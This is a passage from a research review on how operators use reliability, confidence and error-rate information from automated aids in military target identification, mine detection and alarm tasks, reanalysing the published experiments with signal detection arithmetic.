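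The description of the aid also affected students' trust and answers, even though both groups saw the same confidence figures and got feedback after every answer. Students with the "expert" aid trusted it more than those with the "novice" one (2.92 against 2.50), reported an enemy more often (58 against 52 percent) and raised more false alarms (51 against 45 percent), but their scores were no better. Soldiers will also have heard things about their aids, and a confidence figure evidently does not remove that influence.

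Aided and unaided students had almost the same sensitivity, with an average d′ of 0.29 and 0.31. Knowing the odds of an enemy should change the criterion, not the sensitivity, so this result doesn't show that the confidence display was useless. With clearer images, sensitivity fell from 0.79 at 25 percent confidence to 0.45 at 75 percent, which is harder to explain. The message appeared after the image had gone, so it can't have made the students look less carefully. They may have let a high-confidence message override what they had seen on some trials and not on others. The estimate is also unreliable, because each student saw only six clear images without an enemy at the highest rating.

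### Fighter pilots and the evidence behind a classification

Users cannot check a percentage from the number alone. In *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) interviewed military operators who assess the intent and capability of detected targets. They discussed how the operators' support systems might display uncertainty and the reasons for an assessment. In 2014, members of the same group reported an experiment in which fighter pilots classified targets with an automated aid that displayed both.

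The pilots worked with three displays. The first gave written information about the object and no automated support. The second added the aid's suggestion of what the object was. The third also graphed the sensor values behind the suggestion, along with historical values and their uncertainty, so pilots could see how well the measurements fitted the suggested class.

Pilots made the most correct classifications with the third display and also trusted it most. Their confidence in their own decisions did not differ between displays. They took longer with either automated display than with the plain text, and reported a slightly higher workload with the third. They nevertheless expected such an aid to make them faster after more training, which the experiment did not test.

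The third display added the uncertainty and the sensor values at the same time, so the extra accuracy might come from either one or from the combination. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a later experiment, with unmanned vehicles, that varied confidence and explanation separately. The higher trust is also hard to interpret, because an average rating doesn't show whether the graphs lowered trust in the wrong suggestions. A better test would compare how often pilots rejected wrong suggestions with and without the graphs.

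Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, similarly concludes from evaluations in several domains that explaining a system's reasoning and performance can improve decisions and the calibration of trust, but may add work and slow decisions. How much the delay matters depends on the job. Operators in the air-defence scenario of *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) have a few minutes to identify an object, which is probably enough time to study a graph, while Kogler's soldiers have only a few seconds per target, which is too little.

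## Which error rates to disclose, and whether format matters, 2017 to 2021

An automatic target detector marks where a person may be but, unlike a classifier, leaves the soldier to decide whose side that person is on. If it detects one side more readily than the other, its detections still provide some evidence of identity. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, tested how soldiers respond to that evidence.

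Twenty-eight soldiers looked for simulated people in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without a detector. The detector was better at finding enemies in some conditions, better at finding friends in others, and unbiased in the rest. A Motherboard article on the same research programme describes a room surrounded by screens and a modified rifle whose sight displayed yellow boxes around some objects in the scene.

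The soldiers detected targets better with the detector, especially at night. They also told friends from enemies better when a target had a box, perhaps because they found it sooner and had longer to look at it. They shifted their criterion for boxed targets with the detector's bias, but not by enough, a common finding called "sluggish beta".

A box can be weak evidence that a person is an enemy. Suppose a detector boxes 90 percent of enemies and 60 percent of friends, and the two sides are equally numerous. A box then multiplies the odds that a person is an enemy by only 1.5, and the best criterion for a soldier with a d′ of 1.5 moves from zero to −0.27. A person the soldier can see but the detector has not boxed is four times as likely to be a friend as an enemy, which justifies a criterion of +0.92. The missing box is the stronger evidence, but a soldier told only that the detector "finds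 enemies better" could easily overlook it.

Reiner and colleagues concluded that telling soldiers about a known bias "may aid" identification. Hollands told Motherboard that participants who knew of the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. That is probably an improvement if people otherwise adjust too little, but identifications in line with the bias can still be wrong. In the example, a soldier who shot at every boxed target would be shooting at a friend 40 percent of the time.

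Jamieson told Motherboard that soldiers may not get good reliability figures because the information is sensitive and people don't want to reveal it. Jamieson also argued that effort spent perfecting a detector might be better spent communicating what its reliability means. Communicating reliability requires choosing which figure to give.

### The same accuracy with different errors

Knocton and colleagues studied mine detection, not friend-or-foe identification, but they examined a question the combat studies had not answered. They varied the kinds of error an aid made while keeping its overall accuracy the same.

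Seventy students looked at sonar images of the seabed and either clicked on a mine or answered that there was none. The researchers had inserted a mine into half the images. In two blocks of 100 images, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. In both blocks, it classified about 83 percent of the images correctly and had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0, but it gave false alarms on 12 percent of the mine-free images in one block and 24 percent in the other.

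| | Lower false-alarm setting | Higher false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines detected, of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms, of 50 mine-free images | 6 | 12 |
| An alert was right | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| No alert was right | 44 of 55 (80%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |
| All images right | 83% | 83% |

The aid missed 11 mines at one setting and 5 at the other, which is a large difference to a ship's crew, but an operator who knew only the overall figure would think that nothing had changed. At the setting with fewer misses, the alerts were less dependable, but the absence of an alert was a more dependable sign that there was no mine.

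Before each aided block, half the students heard what the false-alarm rate would be. On average, they trusted the aid more than the uninformed students (p = 0.040), although neither group's trust differed significantly between the settings. The uninformed students reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. Their average bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01, where a higher number means more caution. The informed students' average bias stayed about the same, at 1.12 and 1.09.

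Knocton and colleagues regard the steadier bias as better reliance, because the share of images with mines had not changed. A person with a d′ of 2 who made the best possible use of this aid would have almost the same overall bias at both settings (0.02 and −0.03), but so would a person who ignored the rectangles. Telling the two apart requires calculating the criterion separately for images with and without an alert. At the higher setting, the best criterion rises from −0.94 to −0.66 for images with an alert and from 0.69 to 1.01 for images without one. These rises barely show in the overall figure because the aid also gives more alerts at that setting. The published analysis has only one bias figure per block, so it does not show whether the informed students used the aid well or discounted it.

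There is little evidence that any of the students used the aid well, and they got no measurable benefit from it. They were right about 81 percent of the images at the lower setting and 82 percent at the higher one, compared with 84 percent in a later block without the aid. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 2 gets 84 percent right unaided and could have reached about 90 percent with this aid, if the observer and the aid made their mistakes independently. Disclosing the false-alarm rate raised trust in the aid but did not significantly improve sensitivity. At the higher setting, the two groups combined had lower sensitivity and less confidence in their own ability than in the later unaided block.

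The wording of the disclosure may have been part of the trouble. The script described false alarms on 12 or 24 percent "of the trials", but these were percentages of the mine-free images, which made up half of the total. A student who took the script literally and knew that the aid would find 45 mines at the higher setting would have expected 65 percent of its alerts to be right, when the actual figure was 79 percent. The students heard no figure for missed mines, only that the aid might detect "fewer" or "more". As printed, the script also appears to pair the higher false-alarm rate with "fewer" mines, which is backwards, though this may be an error in the article.

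Predictive values from the laboratory would not apply at sea. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, about 6 percent of alerts would be correct at the lower setting and 4 percent at the higher one. Knocton and colleagues suggested that future research test the effect of telling operators the predictive value, because operators seem particularly sensitive to it when targets are rare.

### Predictive values or error rates

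Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had already compared three kinds of figure directly, again in a detection task. Sixty University of Michigan students kept a drifting circle on a crosshair while an imperfect detector searched four drone photographs for a person, whom the students had to report as a threat. They could see either the tracking screen or the photographs, but not both at once, and each switch took half a second. They could accept the detector's answer and keep tracking, or spend time checking it.

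Each student worked with a weaker detector, right 74 percent of the time, and a better one, right 90 percent of the time. There was a threat in 30 percent of trials. One group learned each detector's overall accuracy. A second group learned the predictive values, which showed that the weaker detector was right in 54 percent of its alerts and 92 percent of its silences, and the better one in 78 and 97 percent. The third group learned how often each detector gave an alert when there was a threat and stayed silent when there was none, which was 87 and 69 percent for the weaker detector and 93 and 89 percent for the better one. The students practised calculating their group's figures until they got them right, and the figures stayed on the screen throughout.

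The table shows how often students accepted an answer without checking the photographs, and their average score per trial out of a possible 15.

| Figures the students had | Accepted alerts, weaker / better detector | Accepted silences, weaker / better detector | Score, weaker / better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
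| Detection and correct-silence rates | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

The weaker detector's silences were far more dependable than its alerts, and only the students given predictive values treated the two very differently. Those given only the overall accuracy could not use it to decide which answer to check. The third group's figures, 87 and 69 percent, could mislead anyone who mistook them for predictive values, because they make the alerts look more dependable than the silences. To use them properly, the students would have had to combine them with the share of trials containing a threat, which they had to estimate themselves.

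The groups differed significantly in accepting silences, but not in accepting alerts, detection accuracy or trust. The students given detection and correct-silence rates had lower total scores than both other groups. They lost points mainly on tracking, because they spent so much time checking photographs that were nearly always empty. The students given predictive values did not score significantly higher than those given a single overall accuracy figure, probably because a needless check in this game took only a little time away from tracking.

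Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of acceptance, so if a detector's silence is right 92 percent of the time, operators should accept it 92 percent of the time. This is probability matching, which also affected how Spain judged the students who used a confidence bar. Whether to check a silence depends on how many points checking gains and loses. A threat was present in two of the weaker detector's 26 silences, and finding one earned at most five points, so a check gained less than 0.4 points on average. If checking lost more points than that in tracking, the best policy was never to check a silence.

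Alerts were different. Suppose a student takes one second to report a threat without checking and three seconds with checking. Before subtracting the loss in tracking, checking then adds about 1.8 points per alert with the weaker detector and about 0.3 with the better one. The researchers thought students checked alerts much too often, partly because the tracking bored them. With the weaker detector, though, frequent checking may have been sensible, and the group that checked most on average also had the highest average score.

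These results may help explain why the mine-detection disclosure did so little. Knocton and colleagues gave their students a false-alarm rate, which is 100 percent minus the correct-silence rate. The correct-silence rate was one of the two figures in the pair that worked worst for the drone operators. Du and colleagues gave every group some figure, so their experiment can't show whether disclosing error rates is worse than disclosing nothing. They suggest trying counts instead of percentages, since people reason more accurately with statements such as "13 of 24 alerts were right".

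### Why an accurate figure may not be enough

People may use an aid badly even when they have a clear figure for its reliability. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave participants very favorable conditions. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with a split of only about 52 to 48. An aid that was right 93 percent of the time showed its answer for one second before each image appeared. Participants knew the 93 percent figure, could look at each image for as long as they liked, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

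In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the third, it gave only the colour. Each experiment had 36 participants after exclusions.

Participants were right about 84 percent of the time unaided and about 90 percent with the aid. They would have reached 93 percent by copying the aid and ignoring the dots. If they had combined what they saw with the aid's colour judgement in the best way, they would have been right about 95 percent of the time, and also using the strength number could have raised this to 96 percent. Participants shifted their criterion towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as was best (to −0.54 and +0.60, compared with best values of about −1.19 and +1.19).

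Participants seem not to have benefited from the strength number. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with the number and by 0.55 in the one without it. Awarding points for correct answers did not noticeably help either. These comparisons are imprecise, however. The interval for the difference between the first two experiments allows for a benefit from the number of up to 0.27, close to the gain of about 0.3 that a perfect user would have got from it. The evidence that participants used the aid inefficiently is much stronger than the evidence that they ignored the number completely.

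The unit may have been part of the difficulty, because participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not by how much. For this aid, 2.14 meant a 99.8 percent chance of being right and 0.3 meant 71 percent. Bartlett and McCarley point out that participants could have done without this conversion by following the aid when its number was high and overriding it when the number was low. With a cut-off of 0.5, a participant using that rule would have judged 14 percent of the images by eye and been right about 96 percent of the time overall.

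Two years later, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested whether a better format would solve the problem. Their three experiments used the same kind of dot task and another 93 percent reliable aid. In the first two, the aid's judgement came with a raw strength value, a likelihood ratio (how many times more likely the evidence was under one colour than the other) or a confidence rating. In the third, it came with a verbal expression of confidence, either alone or combined with a spatial graphic.

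Participants performed similarly with all the formats, about as well as the least efficient strategies Bartlett and McCarley compared would predict. The researchers concluded that changing the format of an aid's cues is unlikely to make people use it dramatically better. One confusing unit is unlikely to explain the result, because the formats included a confidence rating and ordinary words.

Underuse also appears with other aids and tasks. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time, and only the two more reliable aids improved people's discrimination. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found inefficient use in a simulated security check. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, aided performance fell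 consistently short of the best possible, and the title describes operators using aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

### Reconciling the format results

These findings seem to contradict *Beyond Identity*, in which participants relied on a combat identification aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the identification signal. However, the two sets of experiments differed in several ways.

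In the dot experiments, Bartlett and McCarley always showed the strength or confidence next to the aid's judgement, as a second item to read. They changed the unit and the wording, and in one case added a graphic, but they did not test a signal that itself became fainter or sparser as the evidence weakened. Their result is therefore strong evidence that changing the scale or wording helps little, but weaker evidence against building confidence information into the signal itself.

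The tasks also put different demands on attention. Participants in simulated combat had to read the display while watching a figure that might be an enemy. In the 2017 dot experiments, the aid's answer appeared alone on the screen for a second, and participants could then study the dots with no time limit. A symbol that takes half a second less to read is a real advantage in simulated combat but makes almost no difference in the dot task.

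The displays also conveyed different information. The Canadian displays showed the aid's reliability, which varied, whereas the dot aid was always 93 percent reliable overall and displayed a strength number that varied from one image to the next. For most images, the number only confirmed that the aid was very likely to be right. The aid was right 97 percent of the time when the number was above 0.5, so participants could ignore the display on most trials without penalty.

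The Canadian team used response bias to judge reliance, whereas Bartlett and McCarley compared aided sensitivity with statistical models. This difference explains less than one might expect, because Bartlett and McCarley's measure should also have detected a format that made people rely on the aid much more appropriately. Their dot experiments pooled the images for which the aid answered "orange" with those for which it answered "blue", and pooling raises the d′ of people who adjust more to the aid, as in the earlier example of the two areas.

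A graphic on a target display can also fail to help. Du and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Fletcher, Bartlett, Cockshell and McCarley in which participants looked for targets among simulated sonar returns. Rings showed how likely each return was to be a target, but they did not seem to improve participants' overall ability to tell targets from noise. The rings were more like the Canadian displays than a number beside a colour name is, although the participants were not deciding whether to shoot.

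The evidence for an integrated display is therefore limited, and comes mainly from simulated shooting with an aid whose reliability changes. The display is still a sensible choice for that task, because no later experiment suggests that combining the two signals does harm. There is better evidence that the choice of figure matters. In the drone experiment, when the weaker detector gave no alert, students shown predictive values accepted that result more than twice as often as students shown error rates. An integrated mesh that showed a false-alarm rate would be easy to read, but the soldier would still have to work out the probability that the target is an enemy.

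## Whether busy operators use the information

Most participants in the format experiments had little to do except judge targets. A soldier may also be moving, listening to a radio and watching for other threats. When users are busy, a reliability display might be the first thing they stop checking, since they can act on an identification without knowing how reliable it is. Or the display might matter most to busy users, because they have no time for a good look at the target and little other information.

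Signal detection theory gives some support to the idea that busy users need the display most. Suppose a soldier gets 100 "unknown" readings in an area where 83 percent of them are enemies and 100 in an area where 36 percent are, and a display shows the correct percentage each time. With a good look at every target (a d′ of 1.5), a soldier who makes the best use of the display makes about 35 mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally. A soldier who ignores it and uses the best single criterion for all 200 readings makes about 44. With only a glimpse of each target (a d′ of 0.5), the soldier makes about 52 mistakes using the display and 75 ignoring it, so the display prevents about 23 mistakes instead of nine.

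This works only because the two figures fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. If they were 55 and 90 percent, as in the earlier example, "unknown" would favour shooting in both areas, so the display would prevent five or six mistakes at either level of d′. The calculation also assumes that the soldier who gets only a glimpse reads the display, which is in doubt.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare busy and unhurried users, with and without the reliability information, on a friend-or-foe task. None of the friend-or-foe experiments described so far made this comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Kogler's soldiers had only three or four seconds per target, but they all had the same limit.

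The closest military study is about air combat. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, from which they directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. On each of four missions, a tablet showed five possible targets, some of them decoys, and gave each a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent. A score above 80 counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the data from each aircraft's sensors to check the score. On two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them.

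Participants followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly on missions where the scores were mostly or initially accurate. The extra task had no clear effect, and Scielzo and Lin thought it might have been too light. Any effect would have been hard to interpret, because about seven of the ten scores were accurate on the busy missions, compared with two or three on the quiet ones. On one busy mission, people who reported a heavier workload followed fewer recommendations and made more errors, but doing badly may have made the mission more tiring. Every participant saw the scores on every mission, so the study can't show what effect displaying them had.

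### Three ways of failing

Busy users may not look at the reliability information, may see it but not adjust their decisions enough, or may follow a fixed rule such as agreeing with every identification. An integrated display could help people who don't look, while people who see the figure but don't know what to do with it may need a predictive value or some practice. Following a fixed rule may need no remedy if the aid is much better than its user.

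For the two areas above, the table shows the share of friends among the "unknown" targets that a soldier with a d′ of 1.5 would shoot.

| What the soldier does | Friends shot when the display shows 36% | Friends shot when it shows 83% |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the display and adjusts fully | 13% | 62% |
| Never looks at it | 31% | 31% |
| Looks for half the targets and adjusts fully | 22% | 47% |
| Always looks but adjusts only halfway | 21% | 46% |
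| Shoots at every "unknown" | 100% | 100% |

A soldier who always shoots is easy to identify from response bias, but a soldier who looks at the displayed information half the time has almost the same response bias as one who adjusts to it only halfway.

Eye movements can separate these two possibilities. An experimenter can sort the decisions by whether the soldier looked at the display and calculate the criterion for each set. If the criterion shifts fully after a look and does not shift otherwise, the soldier is looking too rarely. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tracked eye movements in a comparable setting, a flight simulation with several tasks and alarms of four different reliabilities, from 68.75 to 93.75 percent. The method works less well for an integrated display, because anyone who looks at the identification is also looking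 at the reliability. The experimenter would then have to stop the task occasionally and ask the soldier what the symbol showed.

In some tasks the user can look up the evidence behind an identification. Users who check doubtful identifications more often than dependable ones must know which are which. A drop in checking when users get busier is weaker evidence that they are neglecting the reliability information, since they also have less time to check.

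### Alarms in a chemical plant

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used checking in this way. Across four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant, a task that didn't involve telling friends from enemies. An alarm flagged 80 percent of faulty containers and 40 percent of sound ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5 to 81 percent, so that the alarm's predictive value was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent for different groups. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, then saw a table of the alarm's hits and errors. They also had to order chemicals, using mental arithmetic.

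In one experiment, the students could not check the alarms against any other evidence about a container, so their best strategy was a fixed rule of obeying every alarm or ignoring every alarm. Of the 21 students whose alarms were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, 16 obeyed nearly all of them. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 obeyed some and three obeyed all. Most of the students with dependable alarms chose the right rule, so they were using the predictive value.

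The other experiments let students open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. It became the most common response to alarms in every group except the one whose alarms were right 90 percent of the time. When a check took about 14 seconds instead, students checked only a little less often.

Adding a third task had a larger effect. When students also had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in sequence, they obeyed most of the alarms that were right 70 percent of the time and ignored most of those that were right 10 percent of the time. Checking remained the main response only for alarms that were right 30 or 50 percent of the time.

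The busier students seem to have used the predictive value better. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. Compared with ignoring or obeying an alarm, checking it therefore gained two points on average if the alarm was right half the time, but only 0.4 points if it was right 10 or 90 percent of the time. In eight seconds a student could earn a little over one point by ordering chemicals, judging by the pace of students who had no checks to make. Students with only two tasks therefore wasted time when they checked alarms that were nearly always false, and the third task made many of them stop.

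Their response to the alarm's silence changed in the same direction. With two tasks, students checked almost no silences when 98 percent were correct, but about 40 percent of them when 93 percent were correct. With three tasks, they checked only about 9 percent of silences when 93 percent were correct. At that accuracy, a check gained less than 0.3 points on average, so the busier students were again closer to the best policy.

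These comparisons are between separate experiments with different students, and each group had only 12 or 16 people. More importantly, the students already knew the figures and didn't have to read a new one for each container. The results are encouraging for a briefing that stays accurate, but they don't show that busy people would read a display. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, put the likelihood in the alarm itself in two multi-task studies. A closer test would do this and compare light and heavy workloads.

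The students also treated equal risks differently. Ignoring an alarm that is right 30 percent of the time is as likely to be a mistake as obeying one that is right 70 percent of the time, and the penalties were the same. Yet the busier students checked the 30 percent alarms significantly more often than the 70 percent ones, evidently because they were reluctant to ignore an alarm. For them, obeying an alarm meant clicking a button to rework a container. Soldiers might well be reluctant to obey one if it meant shooting someone.

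### Time pressure and agreement

Time pressure can make people agree with an aid more often, which improves their accuracy if the aid is reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 finding by Rice and Keller that people with a highly reliable aid and plenty of time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid alone would have. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and equalled or exceeded the aid's accuracy. In a follow-up experiment that varied search difficulty, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find.

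Better accuracy under time pressure doesn't show that people paid attention to the aid's reliability. Always agreeing with the aid would have helped the participants in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, because the aid was more accurate than they were. If the aid had been right 60 percent of the time, always agreeing would have made them 24 percentage points less accurate than working alone.

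An experiment therefore needs a poor aid as well as a good one to tell calibrated reliance from automatic agreement. Rieger and Manzey (2020) used such a design for luggage screening. Participants inspected X-ray images unaided, with a highly reliable aid or with a much less reliable one, and the researchers varied the time allowed for each image, with 4.5 seconds in one condition. If time pressure raises agreement with both aids equally, people are probably following a rule. If it raises agreement mainly with the good aid, they are taking reliability into account. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, also by Rieger and Manzey, used a simulated medical search to examine whether an aid can offset the harm that time pressure usually does to searching.

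More information might improve hurried users' decisions, but it takes time to read. Tatasciore and Loft examined this problem in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using explanations of an aid's advice in a task where people managed uncrewed vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that, in a similar task, explanations made people's use of the aid more accurate but confidence information did not. It also notes that explanations can make people more inclined to agree with advice in general. Under time pressure, an experimenter would therefore have to look separately at correct and incorrect advice to tell whether an explanation had informed people or just persuaded them.

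### Cues that are easy to follow

People can also make errors by following an aid when they have no deadline and no second task. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 students wearing transparent headsets to find one object among 48 similar ones, built from coloured blocks and placed around a room. The students first saw a picture of the target for five seconds. They then searched without help or with an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking it, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

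For half the students, the cues were wrong on 17 percent of trials. On those trials, a similar object had replaced the target in the room. The researchers told these students that the cues might not be perfectly reliable and that they could answer "not present", but did not tell them how often the cues would be wrong.

The arrow shortened the average search by about ten seconds. Students chose correctly 89 percent of the time when the arrow was right and 13 percent of the time when it was wrong. With the icon, the figures were 80 and 43 percent. Students took longer to answer when a cue was wrong, so at least some probably noticed something odd about the object, but most of those with the arrow chose that object anyway. The icon made checking easier because students could compare the object with a picture instead of a memory.

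Following the arrow was a reasonable policy overall. Weighted by how often the cue was right, accuracy was about 76 percent with the imperfect arrow and 74 percent with the imperfect icon, against about 65 percent for students searching unaided. The drop to 13 percent is alarming if a wrong choice means shooting a friend, but a display that made users distrust every arrow could easily cause more wrong choices than it prevented.

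Warden and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens, in which soldiers used a cue to possible enemies that was right 85 percent of the time. A head-mounted arrow helped the soldiers more than a hand-held display did when the cue was right, and harmed them more when it was wrong. The arrow also made them more likely to miss important threats that the aid had not marked. A designer might fade the arrow when the aid's confidence is low, which would make a doubtful cue less compelling without giving the soldier anything else to read. The 2023 experiment didn't test this, because all its arrows looked equally certain.

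### After a night without sleep

A study of naval search, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), found little sign that fatigue pushes people towards a fixed rule. It analysed the results of 36 trained service members who stayed awake for about 24 hours. They searched sonar images of the seabed in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the sessions, a program circled possible threats and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The screen did not show how reliable the program was.

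When rested, the operators accepted about 78 percent of the correct circles and 27 percent of the incorrect ones. After the night awake, they accepted about 81 percent and 23 percent. Treating these averages as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.4 before the night awake and 1.6 after it, with a criterion close to zero both times. The tired operators therefore still judged the circles individually, about as well as before.

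This doesn't prove that fatigue is harmless, because the operators were always most tired in the last sessions, when practice may have hidden some of the damage. They all had the program in those sessions, so the study can't show whether it protected them from fatigue. It didn't measurably help them when they were rested, as they found about 79 percent of the main targets with or without it.

Fatigue did affect how well the operators judged their own answers. On a measure where 0.5 means that confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 means that it separates right from wrong answers perfectly, their score fell from 0.75 to 0.70, mainly because they became more confident in their false alarms. Their trust in the program also declined, although its accuracy had not changed. If people decide how much to rely on an aid by comparing its reliability with their own, as Dzindolet and colleagues theorised,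 tired people will know less about both. A display could show them the aid's reliability, but they would still misjudge their own.

### Sending operators only some of the targets

A system could use its confidence in each identification to decide which targets a busy operator needs to see, instead of showing the operator the confidence of every identification. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) tested this in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, using contacts on a simulated radar screen that were either hostile or non-hostile. A program classified some contacts and referred the rest to a person, who decided without seeing the program's assessment.

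The program compares the expected penalty for its own decision with that for the operator's. In the experiment, the penalty was 8 for calling a harmless contact hostile and 12 for missing a hostile one. If the program estimates a 40 percent chance that a contact is hostile, either answer has an expected penalty of 4.8 (0.6 × 8 or 0.4 × 12). An operator who correctly follows the written rules recognises 87 percent of hostile contacts and mislabels 4.6 percent of harmless ones, for an expected penalty of about 0.8. Referring the contact to the operator saves about 4.0. If the chance is 95 percent, the program's expected penalty is 0.4 and the operator's is about 1.5, so the program should classify the contact itself.

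Referring a contact to the operator reduces expected loss by less as the operator gets busier. Kaza and colleagues found that their participants fitted fairly well with a simple model in which a person has time to classify ten contacts in two minutes and answers at random on the rest. With 15 contacts, the operator's expected loss on the 40 percent contact rises to about 2.2, and the reduction from referring it falls to 2.6. The program calculates the total reduction for every possible number of referrals and picks the number with the largest.

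The researchers measured how accuracy changed with 6, 9, 12 and 15 contacts, then tested the method on a new group. Each round had 30 contacts. The program either used expected savings to decide how many contacts to refer and which ones, or referred seven at random. All 14 participants in the analysis had lower average costs with the chosen referrals, and the difference was highly statistically significant.

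Random referral is a weak baseline, however. In the researchers' computer simulations, a policy that always referred the same number of contacts, but chose them by expected saving, did almost as well as the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right contacts rather than from adjusting how many are referred. The analysis also excluded anyone who completed less than 55 percent of the contacts, which removed ten of the 28 people in the first group. Heavy workload may have affected these people most, so the estimates of human accuracy are probably too high for some operators.

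With referral, the operator doesn't have to read a confidence figure or adjust to it. But the program makes the final decision on every contact it keeps, which armies may not accept when the decision is whether to shoot. Referral also depends even more on the program's confidence being well calibrated, because an overconfident classifier would keep doubtful contacts that it should have referred, and the operator would have no chance to correct its mistakes.

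## Confidence information from AI aids, 2022 to 2026

Users of an AI aid may also hear how good it is supposed to be, for instance that the army has tested it thoroughly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the effect of such a description on 9,000 adults in nine countries. They cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths.

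### Advice from a "tested" adviser

The respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to answer, and the picture hid some of the features partly or completely. In most rounds a supposed team member then offered an identification, and the respondents could keep their answer or switch.

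The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", which they call high-confidence advice, or as "still undergoing testing", which they call low-confidence advice. Both descriptions concerned the adviser's history and could have applied to any aircraft, so neither gave an estimate of confidence for a particular target.

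Respondents switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The "extensive testing" description raised switching by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The effect was larger among people who were good at the task. Those who had identified all five practice aircraft switched about 20 percent of the time when a tested AI advised them and 16 percent when the AI was still in testing. Those with low practice scores switched about equally often for both. A person who can't identify the aircraft has little basis for rejecting the advice, so even an adviser still in testing may seem worth following.

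Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's knowledge and use of AI. The estimated chance that people changed their answer on AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least AI background, rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret the peak as overreliance among people who know a little about AI. The switching rate alone can't establish this because it includes both good and bad switches. The outcomes of the switches are better evidence. Among people with low practice scores, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

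### The same experiment at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Matched public | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% | Practice rounds |
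| Switched, adviser "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% | All rounds with advice |
| Switched, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% | All rounds with advice |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | All easier rounds with AI advice |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easier rounds with AI advice |

The last column is an inference from the published counts. The switching rates for the two descriptions add up to roughly each group's overall rate, which was 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public. Each description's rate must therefore be a share of all the rounds with advice, not just the rounds with that description. Each description appeared in about half of those rounds, so the cadets switched about 17 percent of the time when the adviser was described as tested and 9 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public switched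 about 23 percent of the time for both.

The percentages for wrong advice also have a larger denominator than they seem to. The cadets' 3.9 percent is 20 cases out of 516, but 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which they had any AI advice, and about half of that advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues restricted a statistical model to wrong advice, the error rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets still did much better than the public, but they followed wrong advice at about twice the 3.9 percent rate.

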